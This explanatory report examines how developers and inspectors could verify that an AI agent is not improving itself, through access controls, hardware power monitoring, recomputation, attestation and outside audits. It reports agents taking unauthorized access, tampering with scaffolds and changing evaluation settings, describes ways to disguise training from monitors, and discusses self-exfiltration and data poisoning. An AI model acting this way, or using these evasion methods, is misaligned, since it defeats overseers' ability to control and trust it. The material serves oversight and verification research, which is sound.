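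Gains too small to trigger a review can still add up, as in the compiler example. To show that a system stays within a fixed limit, a developer has to compare every new version with the first one, not only with the version before it.

Memory is simpler to control if the agent doesn't need to keep any between tasks. The server can then start every task from the same files and log their hash, so there are no saved notes to review. If the agent does keep some of its notes, someone has to decide which ones, and it is often hard to predict a note's effect from reading it.

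Reviewers can also consider where a saved item came from. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which an attacker contributed three of the 30 records that an agent learned from. Without a check on origin, all 25 candidate skills that came from a single cluster of sources entered the agent's library. A check that required more varied sources blocked all 25. But this check doesn't test what a skill does, so it wouldn't stop an agent from learning a useful habit over many separate tasks.

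### Where training data came from

An agent doesn't need special permission to write training data, because any text it produces could be used for training. The restriction therefore has to apply to the training set.

*AI Data Security* (2025), by the NSA and five other agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain, recommends an append-only record of changes to data, in which each lasting change is a new entry and no entry is replaced. It also recommends that the organization sign the original version and that whoever revises the data sign the revision.

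A common way to protect such a record is to include in each entry the hash of the entry before it. Altering entry 40 in a record of 1,000 would change that entry's hash, so someone hiding the change would have to rewrite the 960 entries after it. An inspector who had kept the original hash of the last entry would see that it no longer matched.

Banerjee and Aarne also want developers to record which model generated each item of synthetic data. An inspector could then search a successor's training set for the agent's work instead of having to recognize it by reading, which may be impossible even in principle. In experiments on "subliminal learning", a model with a particular trait generated data unrelated to the trait, and a second model trained on that data acquired the trait anyway. This happened only when both models came from the same base model, as successive versions of a company's model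 might. The experiments concerned traits rather than skills, but they show that data can transmit something between models that a content filter would miss.

### Training systems, computing and approval

To change weights or develop a successor, an agent needs to start training jobs. A developer can prevent this by giving the training systems their own credentials and keeping those credentials from the agent's account. An inspector can then check which account started each job.

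Limits on computing are a second barrier, but they help mainly against training large models from scratch. The hypothetical coding agent has a server with eight AI chips for 30 days. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, the server can perform about 8 × 10²¹ operations in that time, roughly a thousandth of the 10²⁵ threshold in Europe's AI Act. Improving a small model takes far less computing. On PostTrainBench, agents raised the scores of small base models with one chip in ten hours, and the hypothetical agent's server provides 576 times as many chip-hours. A limit low enough to rule out this kind of training might leave too little computing to run the agent.

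The limit also has to apply to all copies of an agent combined, because a thousand copies with ten chip-hours a day each have 10,000 chip-hours a day in total.

Even a correct total doesn't show what the computing was for. Clymer and colleagues warn that agents could divert computing from approved experiments to unmonitored research. Chan and colleagues suggest that a program could label each job on a company's computers by type, such as training, evaluation or running internal agents. Companies already track their computing closely to manage costs, so much of the data exists.

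Official guidance mentions human approval more than any other control. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, advises organizations to set clear approval points for riskier actions and not to assume that agents will always behave as intended. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that more than one person approve each new model before release and that someone independently check that the released model is the approved one.

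Approval works less well when there are many changes to review. Suppose a reviewer catches 95% of the changes that should not pass, and an agent proposes 100 such changes. The chance of catching them all is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. A second reviewer whose mistakes are independent of the first's would raise that chance to 78%. But if both reviewers rely on the same AI-written summary, they will tend to miss the same things. Chan and colleagues also note that organizations may easily grant exceptions to their rules.

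The Beijing red line allows self-improvement that people explicitly approve and help with, but approved improvements still count against a claim of absence. If the claim sets a five-point limit and approved edits raise the score by eight points, the claim is false. A developer that relies on approval must either exclude approved changes from the claim or have reviewers enforce the limit.

Standards for these controls are incomplete. The US standards agency, NIST, is adapting its general catalog of security controls to AI and plans versions for single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. NIST renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* in October 2026, after an executive order directed federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". By then, NIST had produced a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, but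 no draft for agents.

### Routes that permissions miss

An agent can contribute to a better model without breaking any rule about its account, because its work leaves the system in ordinary ways.

The first way is through published output. If the coding agent fixes a bug in an open-source project, the fix becomes public, and any company that collects public code may train on it. Banerjee and Aarne describe a security researcher who, in 2025, put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek later used to train its R1 model. The text changed how the model behaved, and he needed no access to DeepSeek's systems. They also cite an Anthropic finding that 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden behavior in models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Raising a model's general ability presumably takes much more data, but a widely used coding agent also produces far more than 250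 documents.

A developer can keep its agent's outputs out of its training sets only if it can recognize them. Sharif's draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, would have servers sign each output with a record of the model that produced it. The signature helps while it stays attached, but people copy code without it and mix that code with their own. Exclusion also means giving up a lot of data. Under a rule against training on AI-written code, Google would have to exclude most of its new code.

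An agent can also give advice that staff carry out. Suppose an engineer asks the agent why a training run is unstable, and it suggests a different setting. The engineer makes the change, and the next model is better. The logs correctly list the engineer as the source of the change, but the agent has done research on a successor without having access to the training systems.

Permissions cannot prevent an agent from contributing to its own improvement by advising staff, unless they stop staff from consulting it. A company could require engineers to record when a change came from an AI's suggestion, and inspectors could compare those records with the agent's conversation logs. The records would depend on engineers' honesty, memory and judgment of how much of an idea was their own. A claim about one model and its scaffold does not cover such advice, but a claim about the company does.

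A matching hash shows that one copy of the weights hasn't changed, but not how many other copies exist. There may be copies in backups or with cloud partners and research teams, and anyone can download the weights if the developer publishes them. Someone with a copy can train it further or give it a new scaffold without the original restrictions. Clymer and colleagues also consider an agent that copies its own software to the internet, obtains computing power and keeps improving. They think such a system might become extremely dangerous only after months or years, so testing the original soon after the copying would not reveal the danger.

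To extend a claim based on access controls from one installation to every copy of the system, the developer would need a complete list of the copies and a way to prevent them from running on unapproved machines. Hardware attestation could help with the second requirement.

### Testing a stated permission

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents obtained access that nobody had given them and changed evaluation settings, according to a company account that Mowshowitz quoted. A list of their permissions from the day before could have matched the company's policy without showing what the agents could actually do.

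*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) found tampering with the scaffold in all five research systems whose released records it examined. An inspector should therefore test whether stated permissions are enforced. Using the agent's own account, testers can attempt each forbidden action, such as writing to the weights or starting a training job. Every attempt should fail and leave an entry in the log. If an attempt is blocked but not logged, an empty log from the past month is only weak evidence that the agent made no such attempts.

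Banerjee and Aarne suggest testing data filters in a similar way, by planting samples that a filter should reject and checking whether it does. To test oversight as a whole, Chan and colleagues propose telling an AI system to subvert the research process in an isolated copy of the company's systems, then measuring how often the monitors catch it. This test doesn't measure how often AI systems would attempt subversion without being told to.

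These tests have the same weakness as capability tests, because the testers' failures are evidence only about attempts like the ones they made. A more capable model may try something the testers didn't think of, so the developer has to repeat the tests with each new model even if the controls stay the same.

*Infinity Machine* describes its clean result as "an absence of observed incidents, not a measured rate". The team didn't systematically search its records for attempts to get around the restrictions, and many organizations could not run such a search. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports that 70% of organizations let agents act without human sign-off and only 49% can audit every action an agent takes. If both figures come from the same organizations, at least 21% let agents act without sign-off and can't audit everything they do.

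Some guidance now assumes that controls will fail. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes ten voluntary practices from NIST and two US security agencies for detecting, containing and reporting such failures. A developer that detects a breach quickly can at least say when its claim that the system cannot improve itself stopped being true.

### What the restrictions cost

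The strictest official advice is in *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), which the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security wrote with five agencies from allied countries. It recommends never giving agents broad or unrestricted access and using them only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive material. This would rule out much of what AI companies do with agents, because training a frontier model isn't low-risk and does involve sensitive material.

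The coding agent is a small example of how these restrictions make AI systems less useful. Resetting its memory after every task would undo its eight-point gain, so it would lose a sixth of its fixes. Without access to the training code, it couldn't speed up training either. Anthropic's safety-research agents had to train models, so they could have done almost none of their work under the restrictions in the table. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many of the security measures they recommend also slow people down, which discourages companies from adopting them.

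A company could compromise by allowing improvement but favoring the changes that are easiest to reverse. *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* proposes starting with the change that takes the fewest resources and is easiest to reverse, such as a new prompt. It allows a change to the weights themselves only if that beats both a new prompt and an adapter on the same tests. The early stages run automatically in an isolated environment, and a person must approve any model before it reaches users. This makes each improvement easier to trace and undo, but the company can no longer claim that the system does not improve.

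Another compromise is to grant access only when a task requires it. *Microsoft Targets Rogue AI Agents With Dynamic Permissions, Risk Scoring* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Microsoft advises companies to treat agents like insiders, and is adding controls that grant access for each task and tighten it as an agent's estimated risk rises. An agent could then edit training code on Tuesday and have no access to it on Wednesday. This preserves more useful work than a permanent ban, but it gives an inspector more to check. Instead of testing one fixed list of permissions, the inspector has to examine every grant during the period the claim covers, including what the agent did with it and whether the access ended when the task did.

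## Checking from the hardware whether a model is being trained

An inspector who suspects a developer of falsifying its hashes and logs needs evidence from the computers themselves. Training uses a lot of electricity and, on large clusters, moves a lot of data between chips, and a developer can't easily hide either.

Most research on hardware evidence of training concerns the verification of international agreements. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says an inspector has to confirm both that the work a developer declares ran as described and that the developer isn't doing other work, either in its known data centers or in hidden ones. To support a claim that a model isn't being trained, the most useful declaration is that certain chips only serve the model with fixed weights. If that is true, nobody is changing the model's weights on those chips.

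### How training differs from serving a model

A model answers a question by passing data forward through its layers. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how each weight should change, and then an update to the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so training on a text takes about three times as many operations as running only the forward pass on it.

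Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to detect training from readings that Nvidia chips already provide once a second, such as power, temperature and memory use. They ran 162 workloads on nine types of chip and trained a classifier on the readings. It labeled 98.2% of 30-second recordings correctly, but mistook about 3% of the recordings of other work for training. At that rate, an inspector monitoring 10,000 chips that weren't training anything would get about 300 false alarms every 30 seconds, so a single recording isn't enough to accuse an operator of hidden training.

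These readings come from software that the developer controls, and a dishonest developer could replay old ones. The method therefore needs tamper-resistant hardware to sign the readings, and nobody has built such hardware yet.

Inspectors can avoid this problem by using their own sensor. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip while it ran 17 language models and 25 other programs. From five seconds of recording, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models absent from its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power during the weight update, which happens because memory speed limits that step.

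If an inspector can measure only a building's power use, the best sign of training is a regular rise and fall about once a second. This happens in large training runs because the chips alternate between computing together and exchanging results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that tracks this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. In simulated data, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of power readings, taken only twice a second, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Other equipment with a similar rhythm can also set off the alarm, and a large enough battery could smooth out the rhythm.

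### Disguised training

A developer can try to hide training by slowing it down, mixing it with other work or breaking up the weight updates. The hardest disguise to detect is training only an adapter, a small set of added weights, and inserting the brief updates between long stretches of inference. Gargiulo and Kulp detected this between 48% and 88% of the time, and at least 98% of the time after adding a separate test for the dip in power.

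Rahman and Tajdari also gave the evader a copy of the classifier. The classifier analyzed five-second recordings, so one tactic was to split four seconds of training across two consecutive recordings so that each was mostly inference. Tactics like this worked up to 94% of the time. After retraining, the classifier detected every tactic it had been trained on and between 43% and 87% of the training that used unfamiliar ones. An inspector should therefore keep the classifier secret and vary the boundaries between recordings unpredictably.

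Another approach doesn't require examples of disguised training. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggested that an inspector record a chip's power draw while it does approved work, and later investigate anything that looks different. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested this on one H200 chip. The method flagged at least 99.9% of the recordings that contained disguised training. When Kimpson hid 188 bursts of training in normal work, some only five seconds long, the method detected all of them, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

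| Method | Tested on | Ordinary training | Hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip's own readings (Rahman and Tajdari) | Nine types of chip | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detected |
| Current probe and classifier (Gargiulo and Kulp) | One chip | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with the added test |
| Current probe and recordings of approved work (Kimpson) | One chip | 100% detected | At least 99.9% detected |
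| Building's power meter (Kimpson and colleagues) | Simulation | At least 96% detected | At least 27% detected in five minutes, 87% in a day |

The disguises differ between rows, and Kimpson did not test inserted adapter updates, which were the hardest for the other chip-level methods to detect. His method also depends on calibration recordings that contain only approved work. He set the alarm threshold so that 5% of these recordings exceeded it. When he added 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of recordings, training made up just over 5% of the total, and the threshold rose to the level of training. The monitor then missed the best-disguised run completely. It still detected ordinary training more than 99% of the time, so an inspector who tested it only with ordinary training would have thought it was working. An inspector has to supervise the calibration closely and test the monitor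 with well-disguised training.

An alarm from this method means only that the chip did something undeclared. Kimpson got the same alarm from a run that discarded every weight update and from programs unrelated to AI.

Disguising training also takes extra computing power. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28% to 69%. The best disguise against the building's meter varied the amount of work in each step, and in small experiments it took 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result. That much extra computing could deter a developer from hiding a training run that takes months on thousands of chips. But a ten-hour fine-tuning job on one chip would take at most 37 hours, which almost any developer could manage.

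### How much hidden work a power bill leaves room for

An inspector could also check whether a data center used more electricity than its declared work required. But the same operation can take very different amounts of energy depending on the number format, the numbers themselves and the chip's voltage, all of which the developer controls. If a declared job could plausibly take anything from 100 to 150 joules, a developer that does it with 100 can use the other 50 for hidden work, and the total will still be plausible.

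In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured these ranges on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, a power reading could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's full capacity for the declared kind of work. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work might use a simpler number format that the chip processes faster. One schedule they designed to match the expected energy use could hide at least 41%. The worst-case figure fell to 5.9% when they assumed that the inspector could rerun the declared work under the same conditions and that the developer faced several other restrictions. A power reading alone is therefore weak evidence of how much computing took place.

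### Slowing the links between chips

A large training run splits the work among groups of chips, which have to keep exchanging corrections to the weights. A group that only serves a model needs to exchange little more than text. Scher and Thiergart propose making the links between groups too slow for training but fast enough for text.

The paper's example is Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights that Meta trained on groups of 128 chips. At two bytes per weight, each group has to send about 810 gigabytes of corrections to the weights every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes a second. Serving text at full speed requires sending only about 85 kilobytes a second, roughly 1.5 million times less.

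Developers can narrow this gap. In published experiments, groups of chips trained for 100 steps or more before exchanging corrections, and compression made the corrections about 100 times smaller. Together, these techniques might reduce the traffic to about 13 megabytes a second. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest a limit of 125 kilobytes a second, which would make even this kind of training about 100 times slower.

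An inspector could enforce such a limit with existing network equipment, site visits and cameras, without access to the developer's code. But the limit could make serving images and video impractical. Loading the Llama model over such a link would take 75 days, so the developer would need a temporary faster connection, perhaps every 48 hours, and someone would have to monitor the traffic on it. The calculation dates from 2024, and better methods of training over slow links would require a lower limit. Even a perfect limit would not restrict training inside a single group of 128 chips.

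### Recomputing a sample of the answers

An inspector with a trusted copy of the declared model can check whether that model produced a given answer by asking the copy the same question. Getting exactly the same answer is hard because computers round numbers, which makes the result depend on the order of additions. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. The order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. In one test, a model that received the same question 1,000 times gave 80 different answers with all deliberate randomness turned off.

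*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) handles this by having the developer and the inspector use the same random numbers to choose each token, which is a word or part of a word. The inspector gives the trusted copy the question and the claimed answer, and checks whether it would have chosen the same tokens. More than 98% match. When a server secretly ran the model with its weights rounded to four bits, the method almost always detected this within 300 tokens. Smaller changes are harder to detect. When one model ran on different chips from the inspector's, a slight increase in the randomness of its answers was hard to distinguish from differences in how the chips round numbers. A brief fine-tuning run might be equally hard to detect.

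This is one of the methods here closest to everyday use. Karvonen and colleagues released an add-on for vLLM, a common program for serving models, that anyone can use to check a company that serves an open model. Checking a secret model requires a trusted copy on a machine that neither side could use to cheat the other. Both sides also need nearly identical software. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) gives the example of programs that don't use up a random number when only one token is eligible, which could put the inspector's copy out of step with the server.

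A zero-knowledge proof would let the developer prove that it ran the right model without revealing the weights to anyone. But by one estimate, proving a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights would take about 18 days, after 23 days of preparation.

The inspector can recheck a random sample of the developer's records instead of all of them. If 1% of the records conceal undeclared work, each sampled record has a 99% chance of being accurate, so the chance of finding at least one false record in a sample of n is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 63% for 100 records and 95% for 300, no matter how many records there are in total. If the share of false records is ten times lower, the inspector needs about ten times as many checks for the same chance of finding one.

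This calculation assumes that checking a false record always exposes it. If checks missed half of the false records they examined, the inspector would need about 600 checks instead of 300. The calculation also assumes that the records cover everything the computers did. A developer won't list work it wants to hide, so the inspector has to sample from a set the developer can't omit anything from, such as every minute of every chip's time.

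*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes sampling from everything that enters or leaves a data center. Devices on the center's outside connections would hash all the traffic, and the developer would keep the data. The inspector could later demand random pieces of the data and have a trusted facility repeat the work that supposedly produced them. The developer couldn't invent an explanation afterward, because the data would have to match the recorded hashes.

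This is still only a design, although Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The device would make it hard to get the results of hidden work out of the building, but it wouldn't prevent the work. That is a serious gap when checking for self-improvement, because a company could train a better model and use it for research inside the same building.

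### Replaying a training run

Some claims of absence allow training but restrict what goes into it. For example, a developer might claim that its next model did not learn from anything its coding agent wrote. To support this, the developer could record the training code, the data in the order it was used, the settings, the random seeds and regular snapshots of the weights. The inspector would pick a snapshot, repeat the training up to the next one, and check that the resulting weights match that next snapshot.

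If a run has 100,000 steps and the developer saves a snapshot every 1,000, repeating the stretch between two snapshots takes about 1% of the original computation. An inspector who repeats five of the 100 stretches would have a good chance of noticing widespread false records, but only a 5% chance of catching a developer that falsified a single stretch. Successfully repeating a stretch confirms only that the listed data produced the weights, so the inspector would still have to find out whether the agent wrote any of that data.

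*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way to make each check smaller. The developer records the data that passes between blocks of the model's layers, so a customer can recompute one block inside secure hardware and compare the result with the recorded hash. The method covers both fine-tuning and inference.

Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that developers could start keeping training records within a year, but that a way to replay them would take one to five years to develop. Both sides would have to trust the data center that does the replaying, since the records contain the developer's most valuable secrets. Another unsolved problem, according to Baker and colleagues, is how to recognize code and data designed to pass a partial replay while hiding something.

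### Attestation by secure hardware

With attestation, the hardware signs a statement about which software and data it is running. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the chip starts, it hashes the software it loads, and sometimes the model's weights too, and signs the hash with its key. The inspector verifies the signature and compares the hash with the approved one. Unlike recomputation, attestation requires neither a second copy of the model nor sampling.

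Nvidia already sells chips with a version of this feature, called Confidential Computing. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a determined government, and anyone who extracted a chip's key could sign false statements. Attestation has no measurable error rate like a power classifier's, because its statements are reliable until someone breaks the security and worthless afterward, and the inspector might not know when that happened. Baker and colleagues warn that insecure chips may have to be replaced.

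Scher and Thiergart also describe securing chips that developers already own by putting a separate secure processor next to each chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. In 2024, they thought engineers could design and test a version in less than two years, but would need three to five years to build the same security into the chips themselves. Two years later, IFP does not consider any AI verification technology mature.

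### A consortium and a verifiable data center

IFP reports that, even by optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification. It proposes an AI Verification Consortium, which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would lead with industry. The consortium would decide what inspectors must be able to verify and by when, fund technical teams, and advise diplomats on which agreements the technology could support.

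One of its tasks would be to provide hardware for experiments. A single modern AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and an ideal cluster for testing prototypes might cost tens of millions. IFP suggests that AI companies and cloud providers contribute the hardware.

The consortium would also run a cheating competition. Each team would get a small cluster and sign mock agreements with the other teams about how to use it. Prizes would go to teams that broke an agreement without being caught, and to teams that proved another had broken one. This would address a weakness of the experiments above, in which the same researchers usually designed both the disguises and the detector. One mock agreement could forbid an agent from improving itself by any means, which would test much more than training detection.

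The fully verifiable data center would combine the methods to show that one facility can run frontier AI work at an acceptable cost while outsiders check what it is doing. IFP expects this to take a series of pilot projects and wants intelligence agencies to try to evade the checks. If governments needed an agreement before the technology was ready, IFP thinks they would probably have to rely on large-scale inspections or shutting down data centers.

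Such a facility could verify only the work done there, so IFP also wants intelligence agencies to look for undeclared data centers, using satellite images, infrared sensors and records of chip sales.

### Improvement that these checks would miss

Even a perfect training detector would miss improvements that leave the weights fixed. While the Darwin Gödel Machine was editing its scaffold, for example, a power meter would have shown only inference and ordinary test programs, and recomputing the answers would have confirmed that they came from the declared model. Attestation could detect such edits if the signed software included the scaffold, because any edit would change the hash. But saved notes usually reach the model as input, so an agent could accumulate them without changing the hash.

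Reinforcement learning is another gap, because much of it looks like ordinary use. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes successful attempts more likely. According to Karvonen and colleagues, a model often reads existing text three to five times as fast as it writes new text. If writing an attempt takes four times as long as reading it, and training on it takes three times as long as reading it, then writing takes 57% of the chips' time. If the developer trains on only one attempt in four, the share rises to 84%.

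The developer could generate the attempts in a monitored data center and train on them using a few chips somewhere else. Normally the updated model writes the next round of attempts, so an inspector who recomputed them might notice that the weights had changed. But the developer could have the original model write all the attempts, then train a successor on the best ones. The monitored data center would pass every check because it would be serving a fixed model.

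Small fine-tuning runs could escape notice even inside the data center. A run like those on PostTrainBench takes ten chip-hours, while a data center with 10,000 chips provides 7.2 million in 30 days. An inspector who samples individual chip-hours would have to recheck about 26% of the data center's work to have a 95% chance of hitting at least one of those ten. The tightest power limit, 5.9% of capacity, would leave room for about 42,000 such runs in that time.

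A current probe on every chip would be a much stronger check, since Kimpson detected training lasting only seconds. But it would take 10,000 probes, along with supervised recordings of every kind of work the chips do. His experiment used one small model, and nobody has measured how the error rate grows with thousands of users and many models. Even then, the developer could fine-tune the model on chips outside the data center. Baker and colleagues' proposed system covers only work that uses thousands of chips for months, so that it doesn't intrude on smaller projects.

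Research on successors can be just as hard to detect. Anthropic's safety-research agents tested their ideas on small models, and a developer could test a new training method or data filter the same way. The result might be a few lines of code in the next approved training run. An inspector who replayed that run could confirm that it used the code, but not whether a person or an AI system had thought of it. Thresholds based on the size of a training run miss even more. Until January 2025, the US government required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ operations. According to Kaplan, that rule would not have covered most of the Claude models released in 2026.

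Hardware checks are better suited to a small, isolated system such as the hypothetical coding agent on its single server. An inspector could put a probe on each of the eight chips, supervise the calibration, and monitor the server for the full 30 days. If no alarm sounded and the monitor kept detecting disguised training in tests, that would be good evidence that nobody had trained the model on that server. The agent's notes could still raise its score by more than five points, so the inspector would also have to test the agent on fresh tasks.

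## Outside audits and the written case for absence

Few inspectors will be allowed to attach probes to an AI company's chips. Outsiders who have checked a company's claims about automated research have mostly read its written argument, questioned its staff and studied the internal data it agreed to share. METR has done this for two of the risk reports in which Anthropic explains how dangerous it thinks its models are. In both reviews, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but objected to how Anthropic had made its case.

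### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Claude model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Its main reason was that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The model had done too well on most of the company's tests of autonomous work for those tests to support this claim, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

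METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, explains why the survey was weak evidence. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%.

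Five of the 16 participants initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR points out that Anthropic had therefore counted a missing answer as a no.

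The follow-up could also correct mistakes in only one direction, because nobody contacted the employees who had ticked "unlikely". People may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Staff read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and the key table covered abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that staff could judge how much more someone might get out of a model they had barely used. In its own trial, programmers had believed that AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

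The argument would still have been flawed with a better survey, because whether AI could replace a researcher was the wrong question. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analyzed the results while people chose the research direction, it could not replace a researcher, but progress could still become much faster, with many of the same dangers. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early warning for other fields without arguing that AI would automate AI research first. METR thought this was probably right but wanted to see the argument.

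METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence from outside Anthropic's report, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of credible claims, after months of public use, that the model had automated any dangerous field of science. The lack of such claims is less reassuring about AI research than about other fields, since a company that had automated much of its own research might not announce it. Without the outside evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion, so knowing only that METR agreed would give readers the wrong idea of how good the report was.

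METR recommended a larger and more neutral survey with an option for chances below 1%. It also suggested tracking measures that might change earlier, such as algorithmic efficiency and spending on different research inputs.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had to address a new threshold, which counts it as an early warning if AI doubles the pace of progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public with what it told METR. Anthropic said publicly that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The version it gave METR put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

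METR calculated from the private figures that progress had become 1.97 times as fast by one leading indicator. It thought Anthropic would have informed readers better by describing the speed-up as about two times rather than below two times.

The public wording was consistent with the private estimate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but nobody can measure the pace of research to within 2%. If the estimate had a standard error of 0.3, for example, there would be a 46% chance that the true figure was above 2. Anthropic suspected its estimate was too high, which would lower that chance, but readers of the public version had no way to know that the estimate was so close to 2.

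In its review of the August report, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These judgments are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. Cotra, who read METR's separate assessment of Anthropic's progress up to October, concluded that the company had crossed the threshold by then.

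Audits like these are also slow compared with the pace of model development. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, each report covers events only up to a month before publication, which is why the August one stops at July 15. METR published its review on November 5, 16 weeks after that cutoff. At the recent rate, the length of task that the best models can complete doubles in about 16 weeks. The spring review had the same problem. METR had to point out that neither Anthropic's February argument nor METR's own review applied to Claude Mythos Preview, which was already available.

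### What the auditors could see and publish

METR's access has varied a good deal between reviews. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts of its report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was a much lighter review of that section of the August report, based only on the company's internal version. Misalignment here means that AI systems have goals their developers did not intend.

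| Part of the report under review | What METR used | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research, February | The report, a private supplement and answers to questions | Could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
| Misalignment, August | The internal report only | Could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
| Automated research, August | A private version of the report, extensive internal data and staff interviews | Could redact non-public information |

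A right of veto matters even if the company never uses it. A reader who sees a published review can't tell how many critical reviews the company blocked, unless the auditor is at least allowed to disclose that a review took place. Anthropic let METR say publicly that it was reviewing the February report. METR wants to end general vetoes and let companies remove only sensitive details.

In the autumn, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its wider assessment of the company's pace. According to Brinsa, METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions, but the public couldn't check most of the reasons for its judgment. Members of METR's team also disagreed about that judgment, and readers can't decide which side to believe without seeing the evidence.

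Even METR could not check everything. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it had to rely on Anthropic's scores for those models. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities, before METR reached a conclusion. That check would matter a great deal under IFP's proposal, which would encourage companies that exceed a threshold to move computing to safety research.

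When auditors can't check something themselves, they can ask the company to vouch for it. In 2025, OpenAI answered what METR calls an "assurance checklist" about its model GPT-5, and the answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. A company could give false answers, but an employee or a later investigation could then expose a specific lie.

Auditors also depend on the companies they audit. During the autumn assessment, one member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and assigned a colleague who had no conflict of interest to review that person's work. It also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies, which an auditor needs even if it takes no money from them.

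MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that another auditor, AVERI, took no payment for an audit of Google DeepMind. AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts free use of models from several of the companies. Miles Brundage, who leads AVERI, has suggested paying for audits from a common industry fund or adopting a rule that "auditees can pay but not select". Under such a rule, an auditor could not win a company's next contract by being lenient. Brundage considers financial auditing a warning of what can happen when auditors are gradually drawn to their clients' money and weak standards.

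More people could examine the hidden evidence without making it public. METR (2026) already sorts sensitive information into six levels, and most METR staff can't see information at the strictest level. A second auditor could review the same material under similar rules and say whether it reached the same conclusion. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, so that the company would no longer decide who gets access.

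### Stronger audits

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, from AAL-1 (limited) to AAL-4 (very high). Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield explain in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) that from AAL-2 upward, auditors would have deep access for at least several months. The auditors would study how a company governs itself, manages risk and secures its systems, and interview staff to learn how its processes work in practice. With these levels, a company could no longer report "an outside audit" without saying how thorough it was. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, close to the length that AAL-2 requires, but examined a much narrower question.

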